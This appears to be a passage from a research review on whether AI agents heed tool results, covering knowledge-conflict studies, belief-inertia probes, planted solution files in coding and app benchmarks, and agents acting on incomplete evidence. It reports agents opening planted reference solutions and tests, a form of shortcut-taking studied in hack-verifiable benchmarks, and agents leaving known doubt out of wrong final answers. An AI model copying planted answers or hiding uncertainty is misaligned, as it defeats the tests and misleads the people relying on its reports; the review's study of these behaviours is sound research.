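Repetition had a strong effect in the other direction. A second copy of the false statement made every size of Pythia, a family of older research models, follow it in 85% to 97% of cases. Sun, Bai and Dredze also found that repeating a passage increased models' reliance on it by about as much as adding a written explanation did, or by more. These results matter for several agent experiments later in this section, which add text that repeats what a tool has already returned.

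### Attention heads that favour one source

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it relies on memory or context. An attention head is a small component that carries information from earlier text to the point where the model is writing. Sun, Bai and Dredze report that Jin and colleagues (2024) identified heads specialising in memory and others specialising in context, and proposed switching off or altering the heads that cause conflicts.

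The division may be less stable than these names suggest. Fouilhé and colleagues report that Li and colleagues (2025) saw heads switch roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. The effect of changing several heads at once also differed from the sum of their separate effects. An engineer who disabled the "memory heads" found with one set of prompts might therefore disable the wrong ones for another.

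Fouilhé and colleagues also decoded each layer's partial results into words to see where in the network a preference appears. In all the model families they tested, the memorised answer and the answer from the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the network. The answer a model doesn't give may still be present inside it. In two of the four model families in *MemToC*, a wrong tool result outweighed correct knowledge the model still had. The model repeated the tool result even though a probe found its own correct answer near the top of its internal ranking.

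All of this work uses short factual questions. It suggests that memory and context compete late in the computation, but it does not show that the same components are involved when an agent overrides a tool result in the middle of a long run.

### From question answering to agents

Applying these findings to agents is risky because the experiments differ from agent use in several ways. One is that in many of the experiments the statement in the prompt is false, so a model is right to stick with its memory, whereas an agent that overrides a correct tool result is wrong. The same mechanism may be involved in both cases, but the rate at which models reject false statements is not the rate at which agents wrongly reject correct tool results.

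The format of the information also affects how readily some models accept it. When Varlamov and colleagues presented the same information as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, Qwen2.5-7B repeated wrong values 35 points less often and Llama-3.1-8B 11 points less often. The other three models showed no clear difference. Studies that use passages may therefore underestimate how readily some models accept tool output. Fouilhé and colleagues also gave every model raw text without chat formatting, which is not how agents normally receive input.

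Agents also have rarely learned the exact fact that a tool returns. A model may have learned the capital of Poland, but it can't have learned the status of a particular customer's order. Training gives it only a general expectation, for example that shops do not cancel paid orders. To override a result on that basis, the model has to infer the order's status from the expectation, and the question-answering experiments do not test this kind of inference.

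A prior belief may also survive because the agent has other evidence for it. In *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that use tools to interpret images, a wrong tool output turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). The small models in *MemToC* gave up correct answers far more often. The *ToolGate* agent could still see the image after the tool misdescribed it, which may be why it kept its correct answers more often. The labels are rough, though, because two rounds of automatic annotation disagreed on 35% of the cases about whether the tool's output was checkable or correct.

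### Search agents that start with a wrong belief

Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, tested models in conditions closer to those of real agents. They ran five combinations of model and harness on GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp, three sets of questions that need many steps of searching and computing. They identified each model's confident but wrong beliefs by asking it to answer the questions without tools and then verify its answers. They compared the questions on which a model held such a belief with those on which it was confidently right or had no strong belief.

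If wrong beliefs usually survived the search, agents should do worse on questions where they started with a wrong belief than on the comparison questions. On MoNaCo, GPT-5 in the OpenHands harness did worse on them (30.1% against 50.2%), as did Qwen3.5-9B (26.9% against 42.4%). But Qwen3.5-9B did better on them on BrowseComp (14.0% against 3.0%) and GAIA (63.6% against 31.9%). The two groups contain different questions, so a difference in difficulty could explain any of these results.

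The timing of the evidence is more suggestive. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, mentions of the right answer peaked in the first 10% of the run, so some agents had the right answer early and later lost or rejected it. But in runs that ended correctly, mentions of the model's original wrong answer peaked just as early, so agents may simply start by listing several candidates, including the right one as a guess. The counts also don't show how many failed runs ever contained the right answer.

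Some agents noticed a conflict and then failed to report it. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% on a measure of recognising conflicts during BrowseComp runs, yet it often left any remaining doubt out of its wrong final answers. The verifying agent in the gym search did the same with its simulated distances.

An agent that searches too little can also end up relying on memory. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model, attributes the model's shortfall on open-ended research questions to shallow searching and reliance on its own knowledge. This is the developer's explanation, not a measurement, and it concerns evidence the model never retrieved rather than a result it overrode.

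Retrieved text can also override a correct prior belief. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) describes scientific questions that models answered correctly from memory but got wrong once they began to retrieve documents. Misleading passages often had this effect on some models and rarely on others. The evidence as a whole does not support a general rule that agents favor what they learned in training over what their tools return.

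### Expectations formed during the run

A belief about a folder, a drawer or an order usually forms during the run. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied such beliefs in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator with tasks such as cleaning an apple and putting it in the fridge. In their opening example, the agent reaches a table and the simulator reports a knife on it. The agent then thinks it still needs to find a knife and goes to search elsewhere.

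They wanted to know what the agent believed just before it wrote such a thought. Their method is to add a yes-or-no question to the end of the history, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and read the model's scores for the two possible answers. A language model gives every token a score before it chooses the next one. Let ℓ_yes(h, q) and ℓ_no(h, q) be the scores for "yes" and "no" after history h and question q. The raw belief value is

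s(h, q) = ℓ_yes(h, q) − ℓ_no(h, q).

This is the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", so a positive value means that "yes" is more likely.

The raw value has a problem. A model may lean towards "yes" because of how the question is phrased, whatever has happened in the run. Wang, Leong and colleagues therefore ask the same question with an empty history and subtract the result:

b(q) = ℓ_yes(∅, q) − ℓ_no(∅, q),

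β(h, q) = s(h, q) − b(q).

Finally, they multiply β by y, which is +1 if the true answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". The product, A = y × β, is positive when the belief leans towards the true answer and negative when it leans away from it.

The correction removes the model's prior knowledge as well as a habit of saying "yes". If a model has learned that knives are usually in kitchens, that knowledge also affects its answer when the history is empty, so the subtraction removes it. The remainder is mostly what the run has added. This makes the measure well suited to studying expectations, but it also means that a negative value does not always indicate a wrong answer. If the true answer is "yes", s is 0.5 and b is 1.5, then A is −1, but the model would still say "yes" with a probability of 62%.

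### Three readings of the same belief

Wang, Leong and colleagues collected 100 cases in which an agent's next thought had neglected a new observation. The agents were of two kinds. Some had learned by imitating expert runs, and others by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. For each case, the researchers wrote a question about the fact that the agent had neglected and put it to the model at three points. In the notation used here, these were:

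1. before the action, with the history h_{t−1};
2. after the action a_t but before its result;
3. after the observation o_t had arrived.

Before the action, the belief value was close to zero, so the agent had no strong view. After the action, but before the simulator returned anything, the value became strongly negative, which means the agent had formed a definite and wrong expectation. The observation then moved the value slightly towards the truth, but it stayed negative for both kinds of agent. Wang, Leong and colleagues call this belief inertia.

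In the paper's notation, an action includes the thought that the agent wrote with it, which may explain how an action can create a belief. A thought such as "the knife is not here, so I will check the drawer" becomes part of the history, and the model may then answer the question in line with its own words. The probes don't separate the effect of the thought from that of the command.

The expectation is not necessarily a mistake. If most tables in the simulator hold no knife, an agent should expect to find none. The fault lies in how little the observation changes the belief. Bayes' rule gives a standard for how large the change should be. The bias term b is the same at every point, so it cancels out between the second and third readings. A reasoner that followed Bayes' rule would shift its log odds by

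log [P(o_t | yes) / P(o_t | no)].

A report of a knife on the table is likely if the knife is there and almost impossible if it isn't, so it should shift belief enough to overturn even a strong expectation. A language model's scores need not follow Bayes' rule, but by that standard a slight shift after such clear evidence is far too small.

### What the choice of cases guarantees

The third reading is less of a discovery than it seems. Wang, Leong and colleagues checked their method by comparing the probe's answers with what agents wrote in their next thoughts. The probe had also answered "no" in 96% of cases where the thought implied "no", and "yes" in 92% of cases where it implied "yes". This is good evidence that the probe measures something real.

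But the researchers had chosen the 100 cases because the next thought neglected the observation. If that thought is wrong and the probe nearly always matches it, the probe will nearly always be wrong too. Choosing cases this way therefore almost guarantees a negative third reading, whatever caused the neglect.

The first two readings are more informative and depend less on the choice of cases. They suggest that the error was in place before the observation arrived, whereas a reader could miss the word "knife" in a long description without any prior expectation. Selection may still play some part here, since an agent that expected a knife would be unlikely to overlook one.

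A stronger test would collect every observation that contradicts an agent's expectation and compare the cases where the agent heeded the observation with those where it didn't. If the wrong expectation were just as strong when the agent updated correctly, something else would have to explain the neglect. Without this comparison, the probes also cannot show how often a wrong expectation survives.

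### Telling the agent the truth

Wang, Leong and colleagues then tried to correct the belief in the same cases by adding a description of the environment's true state to the end of the history and letting the agent continue. The belief value became positive, and both kinds of agent completed more of the tasks. The researchers conclude that the failure to update was the main obstacle, because the agents could reason correctly once they had the right belief.

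The experiment shows that the agents could act on the information, but not that the added description worked by overcoming a prior belief. The description repeated what the latest observation had already reported, and the experiments with capitals and passages found that repetition alone can make a model rely more on its input. The description also came last in the input and stated the fact as settled. If the agent had merely overlooked the observation, a second, clearer statement would have helped in the same way.

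The description may also have given the agent more than the fact it had neglected. It came from the simulator's record of the true state, which could include objects the agent had not yet found. In that case, success could rise for reasons unrelated to the knife.

In another of the study's conditions, the agent had to restate the latest observation and then describe the current state before deciding what to do. Methods that required such a description usually did better than no intervention, so restating probably accounts for some of the benefit. Estimate-Verify-Update, which also has the agent compare the result with what it had expected, corrected the beliefs in the 100 cases more strongly. This suggests that attending to the mismatch helps further, although the procedure also makes the agent write different text.

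A cleaner control would repeat the bare observation, in the same position and at the same length as the description of the true state. If the repeated observation worked as well as the description, there would be no reason to think the description had any special effect on the belief.

### Evidence lost in a long history

In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain overlooked results differently. They examined 30 failed GPT-5-mini runs in ALFWorld and 30 in AppWorld, which simulates everyday applications such as email and online shopping. For each failed action that changed something in the environment, they checked whether the agent's input already contained the necessary information.

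In ALFWorld, the agent overlooked information it already had in 20 of the 30 runs and never obtained the information in 8. In AppWorld, the figures were 10 and 11 out of 30. A string-matching script labelled the ALFWorld runs and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the AppWorld ones, which may explain part of the gap between the two environments. The samples are also small, so the true share behind the 10 AppWorld cases could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to a half.

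Jiang and colleagues name two conditions that make agents more likely to overlook relevant facts. One is distance, when the relevant result comes many steps before the action that depends on it. The other is a mismatch in format, such as when a decisive value sits in a long response full of irrelevant fields, or when the tool reports success without describing the new state. They support this mainly with earlier research on long inputs. They do not report how far back the overlooked facts were, or whether agents overlooked distant facts more often than recent ones.

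One of their tests does fit the account. When they told the agent to survey the environment before starting, it gathered more information, but its success rate on the standard AppWorld tasks fell from 63.7% to 61.9%. They suggest that useful facts were buried by the time the agent needed them. A drop of under two points is weak evidence, though, and the agent may have surveyed the wrong things.

*ACCORD* raises success by having a separate agent bring relevant evidence back before each such action. This result doesn't show whether the acting agent had lost the fact or was holding on to a wrong expectation. Bringing a fact back both moves it closer to the decision and repeats it, which would help in the first case and could equally help in the second. The experiment with the true state has the same ambiguity.

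Wang, Leong and colleagues tested the role of a long history more directly. They cut the history in their neglect cases down to the last two turns, so that the contradicting observation was recent and easy to find. The agents still neglected it in 95% of cases. Distance in the history is a poor explanation for these cases, but the researchers had selected cases in which the agent neglected a new observation, so distance was never likely to be the main cause. *ACCORD* also counts facts that an agent read many steps earlier, so the two explanations may apply to different failures.

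The shortened history would also still contain the agent's latest thought, so if the wrong expectation was written there, cutting the older turns would not remove it. Removing that thought while keeping the observation would test this.

The experiments with capitals suggest that the content of the text between a fact and a question can matter more than its length. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted text between the false statement and the question. A 128-token passage about plant cells raised the rate at which one Pythia model followed the statement from 29% to 93%, but lowered it by 38.8 percentage points in one of the Ministral models. In the Pythia models, true statements about the capitals of other countries almost always weakened the influence of the false statement. One Pythia model followed the false statement in 7.8% of cases when true statements came both before and after it, compared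 with 29.6% when they all came after.

A tool response with many similar records could cause the same kind of interference. In the order example, a model would more easily miss the word "cancelled" among fifty other orders than among fifty unrelated lines. This is an inference from small models and one-line facts, but it is more consistent with the format mismatch that Jiang and colleagues describe than with distance alone.

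### Habits from training

Training may also give a model habits about when to check and what to trust. Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents fall back on expectations "likely shaped by training on similar instructions". In one of their examples, a user asked an agent to delete a payment card across applications. The agent deleted it in one and assumed, without checking, that no other application stored a card. In other runs, agents found the right note or document but didn't read it before writing code for the format they assumed it had.

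These agents lacked the evidence, so they did not override a result. But the same assumptions could lead an agent to disregard a result it did receive. The explanation is plausible, but Jiang and colleagues did not test it by changing the training.

A model's final training changes the balance between memory and context, but not in the same direction for all models. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Qwen3 models gave the memorised answer 12.7 points less often after this training than before it. Among the Ministral models, the instruction-following versions gave the memorised answer 20.9 points more often than the untuned versions, while the reasoning versions gave it 5.0 points less often.

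Reinforcement learning can even make agents call tools too often. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) finds that models underestimate what they already know, and that rewarding only the final outcome reinforces their overuse of tools. But an agent that calls tools too often can still disregard their results. The ALFWorld agents trained by reinforcement learning neglected observations that their own actions had produced, just as the agents trained by imitation did.

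## Does changing an observation change what the agent does next?

A transcript cannot show what a model relied on, so an experimenter has to change a tool result and see whether the agent's next action changes. In the order example, the model would continue from "cancelled" in some runs and from "shipped" in others. If the agent promises Friday delivery equally often in both cases, the status did not influence the promise, even if the agent wrote that it did.

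Let h be the history with the real result and h′ the same history with the altered one. The effect of the change on an action a is

Δ(a) = P(a | g, h) − P(a | g, h′).

Model output is partly random, so estimating Δ requires many continuations or many cases. The two results must also call for different actions. Changing "cancelled" to "refunded" is a poor test, for example, because the agent should not promise a delivery in either case. Δ can also be near zero for an agent that does use its tool results, for example if the customer's own message already says that the order is cancelled.

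The agent also has to read the relevant result in time. In one test in *SSCBench*, an airline tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it had not. In 84 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report and checked the reservation only afterward or not at all. In the other 57 runs, it read the true record first and relied on the false report in only 17. GPT-5.6 Luna accounts for 28 of the 40 runs that avoided the error, so differences between models explain part of this contrast.

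When the researchers removed a cue to reread the reservation, no agent saw the true record in time, and reliance on the false report rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115. In a separate check, they changed the true record to agree with the false report, and reliance rose only from 47 of 56 runs to all 56. This small change is poor evidence that agents ignore records they have read, because one of the two models in the check, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had not reread the reservation in any of its 30 main runs.

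### Planting complete solutions

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, made a much larger change by adding the complete solution to each task to the agent's environment. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified (real bugs in software projects), they put a script called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, which the agent operated from a command line, they added a command whose documentation said that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

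An agent discovers the solution when one of its commands brings the file's name or the new command's documentation into its input. It interacts with the solution when any of its commands names it, usually to read or run it. Each agent made n attempts at a task, normally ten. If c of them included an interaction, then

interaction@k = the average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen attempts all lack an interaction, so the whole expression is the chance that at least one of them has one. The formula for discovery@k is the same, with c counting discoveries. For k = 1 the expression in brackets is simply c/n. An agent that interacts in 2 of 10 attempts scores 20% at k = 1 but 78% at k = 5, so the single-attempt figures give a better idea of ordinary behaviour.

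| Benchmark | Model | Discovered the solution | Interacted with it | Interactions as a share of discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
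| SWE-Bench Verified | Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

On Terminal-Bench, agents found the solution in 79% to 81% of runs and used it in 37% to 50%. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore the solutions they discover in most runs. On Terminal-Bench, only gpt-oss-120b ignored the solution in most of the runs in which it found it. The other two models used it in nearly two thirds of such runs. However, agents were instructed to investigate every file they discovered, so even those two models often failed to follow instructions.

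The result is much starker in AppWorld, where agents saw the documentation in over 90% of runs and used the command in under 7%. In one run, the agent had to text any of its user's friends and roommates who had no account with Venmo, a payment service. In its reasoning, the agent listed the eleven available commands, including "solution", and then turned to the phone application.

Success rates follow the same pattern, and they don't depend on how one counts an interaction. The planted solutions raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate by 11.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, 2.6 on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench Verified. GLM-4.7's rate on AppWorld fell from 63.3% to 62.3%, although it saw the documentation in every run. It failed more than a third of those runs, so not needing help can't be the only reason it skipped the command.

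On Terminal-Bench, whether a model ignores the solution file also varies from one attempt to the next. gpt-oss-120b used the solution at least once in ten attempts on 82.5% of the tasks, so for most tasks, nothing about the task itself prevented the model from using the file.

### An extra tool and narrow training

An agent's tools can affect whether it uses what it finds. On SWE-Bench Verified, the researchers compared agents that had only a command shell with agents that also had a file-editing tool. In the table, SWE-Bench-SFT is a version of Command A Reasoning fine-tuned on software tasks, and Terminus and SWE-agent are harnesses.

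| Model and harness | Interactions as a share of discoveries, shell only | With the editing tool | Tasks solved, shell only | With the editing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 18% | 11% | 46.9% | 50.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 18% | 9% | 12.0% | 48.6% |
| SWE-Bench-SFT, Terminus | 23% | 20% | 42.7% | 44.6% |
| SWE-Bench-SFT, SWE-agent | 12% | 6% | 25.2% | 35.2% |

The editing tool made agents use the solution less in all four comparisons, and agents with the tool still solved more tasks. Engländer and colleagues write that restricting agents to the shell roughly doubles interaction. That fits the SWE-agent results, but the effect was smaller in Terminus and slight for the fine-tuned model. The largest drop is hard to interpret because gpt-oss-120b in SWE-agent could barely do the tasks with the shell alone.

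The researchers suggest that an agent with an editing tool goes straight to editing, whereas an agent with only a shell has to look around first. The timing is consistent with this. Among agents that used the solution, the first use came at about step 18 with the editing tool and step 15 without it, so the tool seems to prevent use more than it delays it. SWE-Bench-SFT was fine-tuned without the tool, which points to a habit from earlier training.

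To study training directly, the researchers fine-tuned Command A Reasoning on two sets of successful runs, one covering a broad range of command-line tasks and the other covering only AppWorld. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained model solved more tasks on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but used the solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). With ten attempts per task, the broadly trained model solved slightly more, which suggests that it tried a wider range of approaches.

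The evidence against narrow training is weaker on the other benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the AppWorld-trained model used the solution in 40.8% of runs and the broadly trained model in 50.3%, but the AppWorld-trained model also discovered the solution less often. Once they had discovered it, both models used it about 63% of the time. On SWE-Bench Verified, the model trained on software tasks used the solution more often than the broadly trained model, 21.5% against 14.8%, though that comparison is based on a single training run for each model.

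The comparisons also lack a useful untrained baseline. When trained only on the general tool-use data that the researchers mixed into every training set, the model solved about 5% of Terminal-Bench tasks and almost none in AppWorld. The results therefore show differences between kinds of training, but not whether fine-tuning itself made the model less attentive to observations.

Engländer and colleagues think the cause is training examples in which tool results nearly always fit the expert's plan. A model trained on them learns to fetch a particular fact and act on it, and gets no practice in changing course. They also kept only the shortest successful run for each task, which may have removed examples of agents looking around. They tried three training methods to make agents more attentive, including one that removed and restored files mid-run, but none increased use of the solutions. More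 reasoning and more insistent prompts did increase it on Terminal-Bench.

### Did the agents think it was cheating?

An agent might leave a file called solution.sh alone because copying the answer looks like cheating. In that case the observation did influence the agent, and the low interaction rate would be a sign of good behaviour.

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* tests whether agents left the solution unused because they suspected a trap. For each run in which the agent discovered the solution but never used it, the researchers had GLM-4.7 read the reasoning that followed the discovery and assign the run to one of five categories. GLM-4.7 found no run in which the agent rejected the solution as untrustworthy. The agent said it preferred its own approach in at most 4.9% of these runs for any model and benchmark. In nearly all the others, it either never mentioned the solution or mentioned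 it and moved on.

None of the five categories covered concerns about cheating. An agent that wrote "I should solve this myself" would probably have been counted as preferring its own approach, so agents rarely stated such concerns openly. But a model trained to avoid shortcuts might ignore the file without writing anything about it, and a judge that reads only the reasoning could not detect this.

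When the prompt told gpt-oss-120b to find and run the solution file, it did so in 95% of runs. This shows that the model was able to use the file, but the instruction also gave permission, so the test does not rule out that the model otherwise avoids the file as forbidden. Changing the file's name was a more informative test. On Terminal-Bench, the model used a solution called README.md in 37.5% of runs and one called solution.sh in 37.1%. Agents routinely open READMEs, and nobody would consider them forbidden, so if the label "solution" had deterred the model, it should have used the README more often.

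Newer models do respond to rules about planted answers. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) put reference solutions and tests in a folder with a note explaining what they were. Five agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, opened these files in 23% to 48% of runs when the prompt did not mention them. A general warning to avoid unintended shortcuts roughly halved the rate for four of them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) also found that forbidding such shortcuts in text games reduced their use but did not end it.

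Agents can avoid a planted answer because they consider using it wrong, and this may be an important reason current models do so. It probably explains little of why gpt-oss-120b ignored planted answers, given the README result and an instruction to examine every file. To test this directly, researchers could tell agents that they may use anything they find, without mentioning a solution, and measure whether they use planted answers more often.

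### Acting before the evidence is complete

The agents could do their tasks without the planted solutions, but *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on evidence they needed before they could properly act. Its benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in areas such as customer service, healthcare operations and smart homes. Its agents have some tools for looking things up and others for making changes, such as issuing a refund.

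Each case has a hidden list of facts that the agent must establish before it acts. To refund charge C2 as a duplicate, the agent has to establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it is still eligible for a refund, and what the amount is. A fact counts as established only if the task description or an earlier tool result supports it for the right item in its current state. Reading that charge C1 was $49.99 does not establish the amount of C2, even if the two amounts are equal. If R(a) is the set of facts that action a requires, then

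a is supported ⟺ every r in R(a) is established before a.

An agent can make the right refund for the right amount and still have acted without support. A program, not a language model, judges the log of each run. People reviewed 300 of its verdicts on whether an action had support and overturned five.

Lin, Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash in two harnesses each. On the 131 cases that call for a single action, they measured how often an agent's first attempt to act came too early, counting only runs in which it tried to act. GLM-5.2 in its developer's own harness had the highest rate, at 66.9%. The other nine combinations of model and harness ranged from 37.0% to 50.4%, with Claude Opus 5 at 38.8% and 43.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 45.8% and 50.4%.

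These figures measure acting too early, which is different from ignoring a result. The cases require six to seven lookups on average, and an agent that skips one counts as acting too early even though it has no result to ignore. When agents acted after completing the required lookups, they met all the conditions for success in 93% to 100% of runs in nine of the ten combinations, and in 83% in the tenth. Agents mostly made good use of the evidence they had collected, and their main weakness was acting before they had collected the rest.

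### Removing or contradicting a record

Lin, Cao and colleagues tested how much a particular record mattered by making one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the single-action cases. Without that record, an agent could not establish everything it needed, so it should not have acted. For 22 of the cases, they also made a version in which the record was available but contradicted a condition for acting. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash in their own harnesses, so the results do not cover Claude or GPT.

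Withholding the record lowered the share of runs in which the agents acted by 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted in 47% to 53% of runs. Contradicting the record lowered the share by 55 to 70 points.

The two figures come from different sets of cases, so they don't show that a contradiction has more influence than a gap. When the researchers compared the two changes on the same cases in a second harness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted in 5 of 20 cases under each change, and GLM-5.2 acted in 5 of 22 under one and 6 under the other. Fewer actions also don't necessarily mean more correct refusals, since some runs ended with an invalid answer.

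In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, it called the tool that would have returned it, so the agents had usually looked for the record or for something similar. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called that tool an average of 2.57 times when the record was missing and 1.12 times when it was there. The missing record therefore changed how the agents searched even when it did not stop them from acting. The logs don't show whether an agent had seen that this exact record was missing before it acted, so in some of these runs the agent may have failed to check rather than ignored what it saw.

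The same models can often recognise that evidence is missing when asked to judge the evidence. In a separate test, models received the collected evidence and a proposed action, and had to decide whether to allow it, block it or defer the decision. A decisive record was missing in 33 of the 99 scenarios. GLM-5.2 in its own harness made only five mistakes across all 99, so it handled at least 28 of those 33 correctly. The tasks were partly different, and the models did not have to find the evidence themselves, but the result suggests that agents act on incomplete evidence partly because nothing in the task prompts them to check whether it is complete.

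### Why a reassuring claim made agents more cautious

Lin, Cao and colleagues then kept the record unavailable and varied what else the agent received. In one version, the requester said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. This made agents less likely to act.

| What the agent received, with the record missing | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted | GLM-5.2 acted | Qwen3.8-Flash acted |
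|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 23 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 23 of 43 |
| A warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 21 of 43 |
| The relevant tool responses, gathered in advance | 18 of 43 | 14 of 43 | 13 of 43 |
| The requester's claim that the record was fine | 6 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

All three models acted less often after the requester's claim, and each drop is too large to be chance. The general warning had no clear effect, and gathering the tool responses had a clear effect only for Qwen3.8-Flash. In a second harness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 again acted less often after the claim than after receiving the gathered responses.

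The claim may work by naming the missing record, since a record that is simply absent leaves nothing in the input for the model to react to. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models are poor at noticing what someone has removed from a text, and that they improve substantially when a placeholder marks each gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) offers the same explanation for why models that check clinical notes miss omissions. This explanation would also account for why the general warning had so little effect, since it named no particular record.

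The agents may instead have found the claim suspicious. A requester who vouches for a record that the agent cannot see resembles someone trying to bypass a check, which developers train models to resist. The claim also conflicts with the tool's failure to supply the record, and that conflict may prompt more caution than a missing record alone. Lin, Cao and colleagues describe the result as a response to a conflicting claim, but their experiment does not distinguish between the explanations. Testing a neutral sentence such as "the eligibility record is unavailable" would help. If it reduced actions as much as the claim did, pointing out that the record is missing would be enough to explain the effect.

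### Expected and unexpected information

Together, the two studies show that what tools return can change what agents do next, so agents are not simply following a plan. Removing or changing one record made many agents stop, and planted solutions raised success on Terminal-Bench. The effect depends on whether the agent was looking for the information. Agents usually acted correctly on facts they had set out to find, but they often did not use a complete solution they had not been looking for. In about half of runs, they acted even though a fact they needed was missing.

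In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) falsified tool results that agents had requested. The agents repeated the false content in 68.0% of cases for web search, 40.1% for summaries by another model and 35.5% for calculations. On AppWorld, by contrast, agents used a correct and complete solution in under 7% of runs.

That contrast involves different models, tasks and measures. Using the planted solution also required an extra command, while repeating a search result did not. A fairer comparison would give the same agent the same fact once in the answer to its own query and once in the output of an unrelated command. None of these studies did this, so the evidence that expectation itself makes the difference is still indirect.

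## When is an agent right to disbelieve a tool?

Whether an agent is wrong to override an observation depends on how reliable the tool is and how good the agent's own reasons are. Bayes' rule is the standard for how far a tool's report, such as one of a knife on the table, should shift the agent's belief, and it also applies to tools that are sometimes wrong.

### How far a result should move a belief

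Suppose the shop's support agent is 90% sure that an order is active, and the only other possibility is that it is cancelled. The lookup returns "cancelled". Let r be the chance that the lookup returns the true status, whichever it is. The agent's belief that the order is cancelled should then be

P(cancelled | result) = 0.1 × r / [0.1 × r + 0.9 × (1 − r)].

The first term in the brackets is the chance that the order is cancelled and the tool is right. The second is the chance that the order is active and the tool is wrong. For a tool that is right 98% of the time, this gives

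0.098 / (0.098 + 0.018) ≈ 84%,

and for one that is right 80% of the time,

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 31%.

With the better tool, the agent should change its mind, and it would be wrong to tell the customer that the order is active. With the worse tool, it should still think the order is probably active, but its confidence should fall from 90% to 69%. If it stayed at 90%, it would be neglecting the result, even though its best guess was reasonable. The threshold between the two cases is r = 90%, where the tool's reliability equals the agent's initial confidence.

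The agent can also check before it acts. If a wrong answer causes a loss of L, the expected loss from acting on the likelier status is 0.16L with the better tool and 0.31L with the worse one. A check that settles the question is worth making if the loss from checking is smaller than that.

### The numbers an agent rarely has

An agent rarely knows r, and *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of silent tool failures, shows how hard it is to estimate. The study ran an automatic detector on 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools. The detector flagged 0.80% of the responses, mostly from 54 tools, so an agent that relied on the average would trust those tools too much and the others too little. The 0.80% is also not a true error rate, because some flags may be false alarms and the detector misses many faults. In a test with faults copied from real incidents, it caught 25 of 30 that broke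 a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text.

Whether an agent should trust a tool's output depends on more than the reliability of the underlying service. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a tool collection called ToolUniverse, argues that a silent failure should be attributed to the whole chain of agent, connecting software and tool. A database that is dependable through one connection could return incomplete records through another.

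The content of a result matters too. If a search for the German chancellor returns "11", something has gone wrong, even if the tool has been reliable in the past.

The other unknown is how confident the agent should be in its own belief. The search agents that began with confident but wrong beliefs would have entered 90% in the formula when the number should have been much lower.

An agent can have the right numbers and still make a bad decision. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios with an unreliable partner, such as an adviser or another agent. In each of three rounds, the model chose whether to rely on the partner, check its work or take some other step. The rules and costs were fixed, so the researchers could calculate which choice had the lowest expected cost. GPT-5.6 Sol made that choice 99.0% of the time, and the other six did so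 80.9% to 93.2% of the time.

On 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six and made three new ones. This result suggests that telling an agent how reliable its tools are would not be enough, although the partners in these scenarios were not tools.

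### Evidence of too much trust

Research on this problem goes back at least to *Tools Fail* (2024), which asked whether models notice wrong tool outputs that come without an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that models in that study often accepted wrong answers from a deliberately broken calculator, and that a short warning in the prompt helped them notice. False results also do serious damage in newer benchmarks. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), agents that did well under normal conditions did much worse when the researchers altered the tools' outputs.

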